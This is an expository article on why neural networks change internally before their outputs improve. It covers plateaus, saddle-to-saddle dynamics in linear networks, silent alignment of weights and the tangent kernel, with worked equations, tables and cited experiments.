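# Theories of Why Neural Networks Change Internally Before Their Output Changes

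## What does it mean for internal structure to change before output?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. People mostly track training by watching the outputs, which in many runs hardly improve for thousands of steps and then improve very fast. Learning theorists have several explanations for the delay. Some imply that the network changes internally before its outputs do, in which case someone who measured the right internal quantity could predict the improvement.

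Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to fill gaps in 7×7 grids of numbers. (A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, combines information from different places in its input through components called attention heads.) About 30% of the entries in each grid were missing. Every row was a blend of the same two underlying rows, so the visible entries usually contained enough information to work out the rest. The network trained on 256 new grids at each of 50,000 steps, with all settings held fixed. It soon learned to copy the visible entries, but it filled every gap with roughly zero. At step 4,000 its mean squared error on the gaps was about 0.224, close to the 2/9 (0.222) that always guessing zero would give on grids of this kind. Near step 15,000 the error dropped sharply, and by the end of training it was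 about 0.013.

The error curve doesn't show what changed during those 15,000 steps, so Gopalani and colleagues looked at the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each possible entry and each position in the grid. Before the drop, the embeddings for entries were already nearly in their final arrangement, sorted by sign and size. The embeddings for positions began to group by column only after the drop, from about step 20,000. The early arrangement of the entry embeddings may have had little to do with filling gaps, because copying also needs good embeddings for entries, and the network could already copy by step 4,000.

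### Terms for training and for the inside of a network

The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and training is a procedure for lowering it. The grid run used squared error. Tasks with a fixed set of answers usually use cross-entropy, which is the average over examples of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. *Accuracy* is a cruder measure, equal to the share of examples on which the network's top answer is right. Training accuracy is measured on the training set and test accuracy on examples outside it. The two coincide when every training step uses fresh grids, but they can be far apart when the dataset is small and fixed. In *grokking*, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become perfect. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes grokking from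 abrupt learning, a sudden drop in the training loss, which is what happened in the grid run.

The *gradient* is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Shrink the steps towards zero and the process becomes a differential equation, *gradient flow*:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and L for the loss. Theorists like this form because they can sometimes solve the equation and calculate when changes happen. The *initialisation scale*, ε, is the typical size of the weights at the start. *Weight decay* adds a term −λw to the right-hand side, so a weight with zero loss gradient halves every (ln 2)/λ units of time.

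A *saddle point* is a place where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The smallest example has two weights in series, a and b, with output abx, target sx (s > 0) and loss ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). At a = b = 0 both rates are zero, but making both weights slightly positive lowers the loss. A network that starts near this saddle, at a = b = ε for small positive ε, leaves it slowly because each weight initially grows at a rate of only about sε. This slow escape is one cause of a *plateau*, a stretch of training in which the loss or accuracy barely moves. There are other causes, and *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) still describes the causes in the general case as unclear.

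Most tasks have many inputs and outputs, and the *singular value decomposition* splits such a task into simpler pieces. Take two inputs and two outputs, and write down the average product of each output with each input. Suppose the resulting correlation matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). With a semicolon between rows, it is a sum of two simpler matrices:

(2, 1; 1, 2) = 3 × (½, ½; ½, ½) + 1 × (½, −½; −½, ½)

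The matrix with coefficient 3 links "both inputs up" to "both outputs up". The matrix with coefficient 1 links "one input up, the other down" to the same pattern in the outputs. Each pair of an input direction and an output direction is a *mode*, and its coefficient is its strength, s. The two directions in a pair match here only because the matrix is symmetric. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the right response to the input (1, 0) is (2, 1). A network that has learned only the strength-3 mode responds with (1.5, 1.5), which is roughly right but misses the difference between the outputs.

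A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input partway to the output. A *circuit* is a part of the network that performs an identifiable computation. For instance, after the drop in the grid run, some attention heads picked out entries in the gap's row, and others picked out entries in its column. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not be using it.

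### Putting a date on a change

Let t_int be the time of a defined internal change and t_out the time of a defined output change. Then:

lead = t_out − t_int

fractional lead = (t_out − t_int) / t_out

A positive lead means the internal change came first. Expressing the lead as a fraction of the time to the output change is useful because step counts depend on how fast training goes. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small transformers on artificial languages until they could exploit repeated passages, and used the formation of an earlier circuit as an alarm. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, made the wait between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. But the alarm still came at nearly the same fraction of the time to the ability, with a median of 0.843 over 80 runs, which is a fractional lead of about 0.16.

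Whether internal structure changes before output depends largely on how the two changes are defined. The table below describes one invented run, in which a network trained on many kinds of text learns to answer one type of question. The attention score is the share of attention that falls on the relevant part of the question.

| Choice of definition | Internal change | t_int | Output change | t_out | Lead | Fractional lead |
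|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Attention score passes 0.5 | 4,000 | Accuracy passes 50% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| Different internal quantity | Probe accuracy passes 50% | 6,000 | Accuracy passes 50% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| Loss as the output | Attention score passes 0.5 | 4,000 | Loss on all text falls 2% below its plateau | 7,500 | 3,500 | 0.47 |
| Log-probability as the output | Attention score passes 0.5 | 4,000 | Log-probability of the right answer gets halfway to its final value | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
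| Different thresholds | Attention score passes 0.8 | 7,000 | Accuracy passes 20% | 6,400 | −600 | −0.09 |

Every row describes the same network, and changing only the definitions turns a lead of 4,000 steps into a lag.

In real runs, too, the lead depends on what is measured. In one set of Howe's runs, the median lead for the same ability in the same networks was 975 steps with the circuit as the alarm and 50 steps with a threshold on the training loss. The output metric can matter as much. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes on arithmetic and other symbol tasks. The log-probability of the right answer got halfway to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. (Accuracy registers only the top answer, so it can jump while the probability of the right answer climbs smoothly.) *Flat Loss, Evolving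 Features* (2026) has a starker example, from networks that learn addition modulo a fixed number. Accuracy on held-out sums reached 90% over a window in which the training loss stayed roughly level and training accuracy was already perfect. Someone who plotted only the training curves would call this hidden progress, although a plot of held-out accuracy would show the output changing.

Billa also shows that the choice of output threshold alone can determine whether the internal signal or the output change comes first. The internal signal was the moment when the hidden states for a task spread over the fewest dimensions, and the hard tasks were addition, remainders and multiplication. In the network with 85 million parameters, the signal came first in none of the hard cases when the output change was dated to the point where log-probability had moved a quarter of the way to its final value.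 It came first in 22% of them when the threshold was halfway, 78% at three quarters, and all of them at nine tenths. Billa prefers to date the output change by accuracy, because a network with accuracy near zero cannot yet do the task. That seems fair, but finding that an internal signal always comes first still means little without knowing how late the output threshold is.

A fixed threshold is not the only way to date a change. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for the sharpest upward bend in a curve f, which is the time t that maximises

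[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

for a chosen interval Δ. This rule finds the start of a climb, whereas a 50% threshold finds somewhere near the middle. A researcher who dated the internal curve by its bend and the output curve by its midpoint would report a lead even if the two curves were identical. Noise is a further nuisance, because a jumpy curve can cross a threshold and come straight back. Hence the common requirement that the new level hold for a while: three checkpoints in a row for Billa, 50 updates in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026).

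### Order, delay and lead

Three different claims about plateaus are easy to confuse: that learning happens in an order, that learning is delayed, and that the network changes internally before its output changes.

Plenty of evidence shows that networks learn some things before others. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from language models, which learn syntax before semantics, and the frequencies of single words before those of pairs and triples. But a network's internals and outputs could change together at every stage of such a sequence, so the sequence alone doesn't show that internal changes come first.

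A delay before the output changes does not imply that internal structure changed first, either. A network near a saddle point may change very little anywhere until everything changes at once. The length of a delay also does not reveal its cause. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports tests of seven explanations for one plateau. Six failed, and the test of the seventh was inconclusive. One failed explanation was that the network needs random noise to get over a barrier. If so, noisier training should have ended the plateau sooner, but it made the plateau last longer.

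*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports an experiment in which freezing a network's deeper layers partway through training flattened a falling loss, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. A measure of feature learning inside the network kept rising in both cases. The plateau, and therefore any lead of internal change over output change, depended on what lay between the changing weights and the output, so a theory that describes only the internal quantity will get the lead wrong. In Billa's larger models, easy tasks such as copying showed no lead, because the networks learned them while the internal change was still under way.

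A theory that predicts internal change before output change has to name an internal quantity in advance and give separate timescales for that quantity and the output. Naming the quantity afterwards is much easier and much more common. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers typically work out a finished mechanism and then trace it back through saved checkpoints, and that nearly all the evidence for early warning is of this retrospective kind. This is a problem because, in a network with millions of weights, some internal quantity will almost always have changed before the output did.

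In a toy example, a theory has some quantity that grows as εe^(st). The internal change occurs when the quantity passes 0.1, and the output changes when it passes 0.5. The lead is then (ln 5)/s, or about 1.6/s, whatever the value of ε. As a fraction of the time until the output changes, the lead does depend on ε: it is 0.26 for ε = 0.001 and 0.12 for ε = 0.000001. A theory of this form predicts that smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before the output changes but leave the lead unchanged, which an experiment could check. The lead in this example is somewhat less interesting than it first appears, because it is only the time between two thresholds on one curve.

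Three families of theory offer explanations for the delay between internal change and output change. In theories of step-by-step learning, a network with small initial weights stays near one saddle point after another and learns something new, such as another mode, each time it leaves one. In theories of weak features, the signal along a useful direction starts too small to affect accuracy and grows during the plateau until it does. In theories of circuit competition, a network first memorises its training data, and weight decay then slowly favours a general solution that fits the same data with smaller weights.

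## Why do linear networks learn in steps?

The mathematics of step-by-step learning is cleanest in linear networks, which only multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x from an input x. The second layer changes how the network learns, but it doesn't let the network represent anything a single layer couldn't, because W₂W₁ is just another matrix. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training equations for a special choice of starting weights and got the same long plateaus and sudden drops in error seen in ordinary networks.

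### The solution for one mode

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the loss is squared error, and training follows gradient flow. The correlation matrix between inputs and outputs then contains everything the network can learn from the data. This matrix splits into modes, each with its own strength s. The earlier example had modes of strength 3 and 1. Raising the 3 to a 4 gives a matrix with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), so the correct output for the input (1, 0) is now (2.5, 1.5).

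The special starting weights work as follows. The first layer connects each mode's input direction to its own direction among the hidden units, with weight a. The second layer connects that hidden direction to the mode's output direction, with weight b. The hidden directions of different modes are perpendicular, and there are no other connections. Weights like these are *aligned* with the data. For general starting weights the equations contain terms through which the modes interfere with each other, and these make them hard to solve. For aligned weights the interference terms are zero and stay zero, so each mode behaves like the two-weight network described earlier: a grows at the rate b(s − ab)/τ and b at the rate a(s − ab)/τ, where τ is one over the learning rate. The product u = ab measures how far the network has learned the mode, and it climbs from nearly 0 to s. By the product rule,

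τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at u₀, grows exponentially and levels off at s:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

Setting u = s/2 gives the time to half strength:

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

The wait depends much more on the mode's strength s than on the size of the initial weights. Doubling s roughly halves the wait, while making every initial weight ten times smaller (and so u₀ = ε² a hundred times smaller) adds only about 2.3τ/s.

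If ε = 0.01, then u₀ = 0.0001. The strength-4 mode reaches half strength at about 1.3τ and the strength-1 mode at about 4.6τ. The loss is the sum of ½(s − u)² over the two modes.

| Time | u for the strength-4 mode | u for the strength-1 mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5τ | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 8.48 |
| 1τ | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 7.43 |
| 1.5τ | 3.21 | 0.002 | 0.81 |
| 2τ | 3.98 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
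| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 6τ | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The loss plateaus near 8.5, drops, plateaus again just under 0.5, and then drops again. On the second plateau, at 2τ, the network's response to (1, 0) is about (1.99, 1.99) rather than (2.5, 1.5).

Real networks don't start out aligned, so Saxe and colleagues also simulated a linear network starting from small random weights. The task had 32 inputs, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree of categories. The formula reasonably approximated the simulated curves for individual modes. It also approximated the curves of a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, though they thought that match probably depended on the task. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer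 linear network on a task with five modes. With noise from training on small random batches, the network still learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but more slowly.

### Why growth is slow near zero

A change in a is multiplied by b before it reaches the output. When b is 0.01, the gradient for a is therefore a hundredth of what it would be if b were 1, and the same holds with a and b swapped. In the equation for u, this effect appears as the factor a² + b², which is only 0.0002 at the start of the worked example.

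A one-layer network has no such factor. Its weight on each mode obeys τ du/dt = s − u, and from a start at zero the solution is

u(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Every mode, strong or weak, now reaches half strength at 0.69τ. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) describes the path as a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. The modes are learned without plateaus and in no particular order, although the data and the final function are the same as in the two-layer case. The steps therefore come from multiplying layers together, and the data only determine their order.

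Both layers also have to start small. With a = 1 and b = 0, the product u starts at zero, but a² + b² = 1, so u grows quickly from the start. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the two-layer equations for a wide range of imbalances between the layers. The same overall weight scale can produce very different learning curves, depending on how that scale is divided between the layers.

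Extra layers make the wait much longer, because the gradient for each layer then contains the product of all the others. For three layers with equal weights, the equation of Saxe and colleagues becomes

τ du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u)

With ε = 0.01 again, a strength-1 mode takes about 99τ to reach half strength, compared with 4.6τ in two layers. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, give the general rule: the time to leave the starting region grows like ln(1/ε) for two layers and like 1/ε^(L−2) for L > 2 layers. (They write α for the initialisation scale.)

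### From one saddle point to the next

The first plateau in the table is the slow escape from the saddle point at the origin, and the second is a slow escape from a different saddle point. If a network has learned the strength-4 mode perfectly and both of its weights for the strength-1 mode are zero, the learned mode has no error left, so its weights have no gradient. The unlearned mode's weights are at the saddle point of the two-weight network, a = b = 0, so they have no gradient either, but the loss would fall if both grew. Any partly learned solution, in which some modes are complete and the rest have zero weights, is a saddle point for the same reason.

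Jacot and colleagues proposed that a linear network with tiny initial weights visits a sequence of saddle points, each with a higher rank than the last (the rank is the number of modes in W₂W₁, or in the longer product for a deeper network). They called this *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Their starting weights were random, so the argument doesn't depend on alignment. They proved that as ε goes to zero, and provided one mode is strictly the strongest, training first goes from the origin to a saddle point of rank one, with probability 1 in networks of up to three layers and at least ½ in deeper ones. They left the later moves as a conjecture, partly because they couldn't rule out that training approaches the second saddle point from an unfavorable direction. Their experiments fit the conjecture. In one, a four-layer network that had to fill in a 10×10 matrix of rank three went through three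 plateaus.

For two layers the whole staircase now has a proof, at least for some kinds of starting weights. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, give a version in which the first layer starts random and the second starts at zero. In the limit of small weights, a mode of strength s switches on at about

t = (τ/s) ln(1/ε)

which agrees with the aligned solution to leading order. (Their parameter ρ is roughly ε² in the notation used here.) The waits grow with ln(1/ε) while each jump takes about as long as before, so smaller initial weights make the steps look sharper relative to the length of the run.

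Martin and colleagues also show that when a large network learns very many modes with closely spaced strengths, the individual drops in loss merge into a smooth decline, even though the network still learns the modes from strongest to weakest. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence against step-by-step learning.

Proofs also exist for *diagonal* linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends them to deep diagonal networks with generic starting directions. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem for deeper networks in general.

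Similar plateaus appeared in statistical physics well before this work. In 1995 Saad and Solla studied *soft committee machines*, networks that add up the outputs of a few nonlinear hidden units. A "student" network learned to imitate a "teacher" network of the same type, seeing each example only once. In their review *Neural networks*, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) explain that a small set of differential equations for the overlaps between student and teacher units is enough to follow the error through training. The plateau comes from a symmetry, since swapping two hidden units doesn't change the network's output. Early in training, the student's units all come to resemble the teacher's units about equally, and none of them specialises. According to *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, learning lingers near these symmetric points, which repel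 it, until it escapes and the units specialise.

The plateaus depend on the training rule as well as the symmetry. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the output, eliminates the plateaus in the limit of a low learning rate. Plateaus in both linear and nonlinear networks are slow escapes from saddle points, caused by small weights in linear networks and by interchangeable units in nonlinear ones.

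### Does anything change before the output?

In the aligned solution, the network responds to a mode's input direction with u times the mode's output direction. The internal quantity that the theory tracks, u, is therefore also the size of the output along that direction. For any threshold on u, the internal change and the output change happen at the same time, so the lead is zero for every s and ε. The theory gives formulas that predict the order and delay of learning, but it doesn't predict an internal change before the output change.

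The strong mode, learned in the first step of the staircase, reaches half strength 3.3τ before the weak mode, learned in the second. This isn't a case of internal change preceding a change in output, because learning the strong mode already produces a large drop in the loss. The weak mode also doesn't depend on the strong one, and would still reach half strength at 4.6τ if the data contained no strong mode.

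Something is happening during the plateau, of course. In the first 2.3τ, half of its wait, the strength-1 mode grows a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. On an ordinary plot that is a flat line. On a logarithmic plot it is a straight line with slope 2s/τ from the very beginning, and one can forecast from it. The mode's values at 1τ and 2τ are 0.00074 and 0.0054, and their ratio implies s ≈ 1 and a time to half strength of about 4.6τ, which is correct. But nobody would need to open up the network to make this forecast. The difference between the two outputs for the input (1, 0) equals u for the weak mode, so precise measurements of the output would do just as well. (With three layers even the logarithmic plot is less help. The mode grows only about eightfold in the first half of its much longer wait.)

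We can easily create a lead here by choosing a different internal quantity. A single weight, a = √u, reaches half its final value when u is only s/4, which is 0.55τ/s before u reaches s/2. For the strength-1 mode in the example, that would be a fractional lead of 0.12. If we instead date the output change to when that mode's share of the loss has halved, the lead shrinks to 0.11τ/s. As in the earlier toy example, both leads are only gaps between two thresholds on one curve. A probe would be even more misleading. The hidden units carry a faint signal of each mode from the start, and a probe can amplify it, so with exact arithmetic the probe would succeed before any training.

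Corlouer and colleagues report a signal that looks more promising. The random jitter that small batches cause in a mode's strength peaks before the network has fully learned the mode. How far the peak precedes the output change depends on what counts as the change. For two layers and noiseless targets, their formula puts the peak at u = s/2, when the output is halfway through its change. For four layers, the peak comes at u = 0.6s. Someone could use the peak to predict that the network will soon finish learning a mode, but by then the loss has already fallen a long way.

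Measuring the output by accuracy can make its change appear even earlier. At time zero, the network in the example responds to (1, 0) with (0.0001, 0). The first output is correctly the larger one, so the network's top answer is right while the loss is still 8.5. Gusev and colleagues studied this effect in linear networks with random starting weights. Accuracy can climb early, while the outputs are tiny and the loss is flat, then fall as a few strong modes come to dominate the outputs. It recovers once the loss starts to drop. For one simple task, they proved that in the limit accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0 and returns to 100%. Dating the output change by the first rise in accuracy would therefore place it before any visible growth in the modes.

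Internal changes don't precede output changes in this model because it assumes the weights are aligned from the start. Every direction in the network is already correct and stays fixed, so only the mode strengths change, and those are visible in the output. This is true even if the layers are unequal, because a² − b² never changes during training, so u still determines both weights. Random weights first have to turn towards the data's modes, and Martin and colleagues show that this can happen while the loss is still at its initial value.

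## Do weights point the right way before the loss falls?

In a two-layer linear network with small random initial weights, the weights align with the task's directions before the loss falls. Alignment takes a time of about 1/s, however small the weights are at the start. The loss stays flat until the weights have also grown, which takes longer the smaller they start. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this *silent alignment* in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. A network that starts aligned has no such phase, because its weights only need to grow.

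### How small weights turn

Take a network with a single output a·Wx, where the matrix W holds the first-layer weights and the vector a holds one output weight per hidden unit. The right answer for an input x is sβ·x, where β is a vector of length 1. The task therefore has one mode, with strength s and input direction β. Suppose again that the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and measure time in units of τ. Gradient flow gives

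da/dt = W(sβ − Wᵀa)

dW/dt = a(sβ − Wᵀa)ᵀ

The vector Wᵀa is what the network currently has in place of sβ. When every weight is about ε, this product is of order ε², which is negligible next to sβ. Dropping it leaves equations that are easy to solve:

da/dt = sWβ

dW/dt = saβᵀ

For a single hidden unit, let a now be its output weight, p the part of its incoming weights along β, and q the part along some direction perpendicular to β. The equations become

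da/dt = sp, dp/dt = sa, dq/dt = 0

The sum a + p grows like e^(st), the difference a − p shrinks like e^(−st), and q stays where it was. The incoming weights get longer only along β, so they swing round towards it. (If a + p starts out negative, they swing towards −β. The output weight then becomes negative too, so the unit still contributes the right thing to the output.)

The table follows a network with two inputs and one hidden unit, using the full equations with s = 1. All three weights start at 0.01. As before, u = ap is the size of the output along β.

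| Time | Angle between incoming weights and β | u | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 20° | 0.0007 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 7.7° | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 2.9° | 0.04 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 1.1° | 0.23 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.4° | 0.69 | 0.049 |

By time 2 the weights have done more than four fifths of their turning, and the loss has fallen by 1%.

During the plateau, the tangent of the angle in this example is e^(−st). This doesn't depend on ε, so starting with smaller weights would not change how fast they turn. The number of inputs does matter, because a random vector with many entries is nearly perpendicular to β. If a unit has 784 inputs and all its weights start at about the same size, the part along β has to grow 28-fold to match the rest, which takes about 3.3/s regardless of ε.

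Once the weights have turned, the network is in the aligned state that Saxe and colleagues assumed from the start, and u follows their S-shaped curve. Atanasov and colleagues put the fall in the loss at a time of order (1/s) ln(s/ε²), compared with 1/s for alignment. (They write σ for ε. The constant in front is rough, since the S-shaped curve reaches half strength at half that time.)

### Measuring alignment with the tangent kernel

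An angle to β is hard to define in a nonlinear network, so Atanasov and colleagues measured alignment with the *tangent kernel*, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. For inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w)

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all the weights w. If K(x, x′) is large and positive, a step that raises the output for x′ also raises it for x. The alignment score compares the table of K for all pairs of training examples with the list of targets y:

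yᵀKy / (‖K‖ |y|²)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The score is 1 when K(x, x′) is proportional to the product of the targets for x and x′. A step on any example then changes all the outputs in proportion to their targets. Doubling K leaves the score unchanged, so it measures the kernel's shape but not its size.

For the two-layer linear network, the kernel is

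K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ + |a|² x·x′

As the weights turn, K approaches a multiple of xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′, where I is the identity matrix. K is then twice as strong along β as in any other direction. If the inputs are uncorrelated, K keeps this shape for the rest of training and only its size changes.

The change in the tangent kernel's shape helps the network learn. In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon (2021) trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits. It learned much faster than a model whose kernel stayed frozen at its starting value. Scaling the frozen kernel up to the size of the network's final kernel didn't close the gap, so the kernel's growth alone could not explain the network's speed.

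The alignment score depends only on the training labels and the network's gradients, so researchers could compute it during a plateau without knowing what the finished network will look like. Silent alignment therefore meets both requirements set out earlier for a theory that predicts a lead.

### Experiments on images

Atanasov and colleagues first tested the prediction on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset. They *whitened* the images, transforming them so that the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The network had two layers of weights and ReLU hidden units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. Its alignment score levelled off near t = 50, but the loss and the size of the kernel did not begin to move until around t = 300.

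The internal change ends at roughly t = 50 and the loss begins to change at t = 300, which gives a lead of about 250 and a fractional lead of about 0.83. Mismatched thresholds can't explain this lead, because it is measured from the end of the first change to the beginning of the second. Measuring from midpoint to midpoint would make it longer.

A second check uses the trained network's predictions. If the kernel finishes changing shape while the outputs are still tiny, the final network should behave like kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. On new MNIST images, kernel regression with the network's final kernel closely matched the network's predictions, but regression with the starting kernel did not.

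The effect also appeared on 1,000 whitened colour photographs from two classes of the CIFAR-10 collection. The most realistic test used a Wide-ResNet, a type of deep image-recognition network, with eight trainable layers and 100 whitened photographs. Alignment had finished by the time the kernel started to grow appreciably. But the first layer's weights didn't start small. Their scale was 6.0, compared with 0.3 for most other layers, because small weights there made learning less stable and alignment worse.

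There is a rough argument for expecting the effect outside linear networks. When a two-layer ReLU network starts from weights of size ε, the gradients that make up its kernel change faster than the loss, in relative terms, by a factor of order 1/ε², or about 10,000 for ε = 0.01. This shows that the kernel starts to change before the loss does, but Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the kernel finishes changing first.

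### Why correlated inputs spoil the effect

Suppose that a target depends only on the first of two inputs, so β = (1, 0), and that the inputs have unit variance and a correlation of 0.6. The second input adds no information once the first is known, but it predicts the target on its own. The gradient therefore increases the weights on both inputs early in training.

In general, if Σ is the correlation matrix of the inputs, the early equation for the first layer becomes

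dW/dt = saβᵀΣ

and the weights turn towards Σβ instead of β. In the example Σβ = (1, 0.6), which is 31° away from β. An output along this direction, at the best possible size, would remove 89% of the loss. To remove the remaining 11%, the weights have to turn back by 31°, which they can do only once the output is large enough to affect the gradient. By then the loss is already falling.

Whether the weights still change before the loss falls depends on which change we date. They first turn towards Σβ while the loss is flat, but they reach their final arrangement only after the loss has mostly fallen. If we defined t_int by comparing checkpoints with the finished network, we would therefore find little or no lead.

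Martin and colleagues expect early alignment even without whitening, because the terms involving the input correlations are negligible while the weights are small. This does not conflict with the example, because they mean alignment with the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs, which here points along Σβ. The weights align with that matrix early whether or not the inputs are whitened. With whitened inputs, this is also the direction of the final solution.

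Atanasov and colleagues tested the role of correlations by whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to different degrees. With fully whitened images, the alignment score of a two-layer ReLU network approached its final value very quickly. With less whitening, alignment took longer and kept changing while the loss fell. The loss curve also changed from a single S-shape to a decline spread over many timescales. With raw photographs, the Wide-ResNet's loss fell a long way before alignment was complete.

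Raw data are almost never white, so this looks like a severe limitation, but later experiments are more encouraging. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided each network's output by a large constant, so that the weights had to grow a great deal to make the output big enough. They trained several kinds of image network on fresh batches of data at every step. Long plateaus followed, and they report silent alignment in "a much broader class of realistic settings" than the earlier work on whitened data. They showed that alignment in the last hidden layer rose before the loss dropped, which is a weaker result than the one on whitened MNIST, where alignment was complete before the loss moved.

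A quite different training rule can also make the weights point the right way before the loss falls much. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* analyzes an infinitely wide ReLU network trained with steps that stay the same length however small the gradient becomes. Under certain conditions, including small, fixed output weights, the network provably learns the relevant input directions exactly while the loss is still within 1% of its starting value.

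### How long the lead should be

For two-layer linear networks with many outputs, Martin and colleagues proved that the two timescales separate. The proof assumes white inputs. As the squared initial weight scale ρ (about ε²) goes to zero, the loss at any fixed time stays at its starting value, although the network's directions are already turning towards those of the data. Written with ρ, the switch-on time given earlier for a mode of strength s is

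t = ln(1/ρ) / (2s)

Subtracting the alignment time gives the lead. No single choice of alignment time is right, so the table gives two for s = 1. In the one-unit example above, the weights were 20° from β at time 1 and 3° from it at time 3.

| ρ | Mode learned at | Lead from time 1 | Fractional lead | Lead from time 3 | Fractional lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.57 | −0.7 | −0.30 |
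| 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.78 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.2 | 8.2 | 0.89 | 6.2 | 0.67 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the formula is for very small ρ. But it suggests that with moderately small weights, turning and growing overlap so much that the threshold determines whether the lead is positive or negative.

Smaller initial weights delay the learning of the mode but not the alignment, so the lead grows by the full delay (2.3/s for weights ten times smaller), whichever alignment time one picks. But in the toy example at the start, smaller weights left the lead unchanged. An experimenter can therefore test which kind of lead a network has by shrinking the initial weights and seeing whether the lead gets longer.

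Martin and colleagues in effect ran this test in simulation. Their networks had d = 500 inputs, 500 outputs and 375 hidden units, and the data contained 275 modes. For each of several values of ρ, they measured how far the network's input directions were from those of the data, averaged over ten runs. Early in training, the alignment curves for different ρ all approached the same theoretical curve, while the loss began to fall later for smaller ρ. When they divided time by ln(1/ρ), the loss curves lined up instead. They conclude that the loss is "a poor clock" for learning of this kind.

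With many modes, alignment can take much longer than 1/s. To separate two modes, the network has to amplify one direction more than the other, which takes a time of order one over the gap in their strengths. Suppose the strengths are 1 and 0.9, with ρ = 10⁻⁴. By time 4.6, when the network learns the stronger mode, it has amplified that direction only about 1.6 times as much as the other. It has turned towards the plane that contains both modes without properly separating them. The separation time still doesn't depend on ρ, so for small enough initial weights the network separates the modes before the loss falls.

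A strong mode can also end the plateau before a weak one has aligned. In the earlier example with strengths 4 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the weak mode would need a time of about 1 to align from a random start, and the strong mode reaches half strength at about 1.3. The loss is therefore already dropping as the weak mode finishes turning. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the strong mode would reach half strength at about 3.6, which leaves a clear gap. (All of these timescales are for two layers. In deeper linear networks, alignment and growth slow down together as ε shrinks.)

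### Does alignment also come before accuracy?

The experiments above measured how long the weights point the right way before the loss falls. The equations imply that this lead can be much shorter, or absent, when measured against accuracy instead, but this is not an experimental finding.

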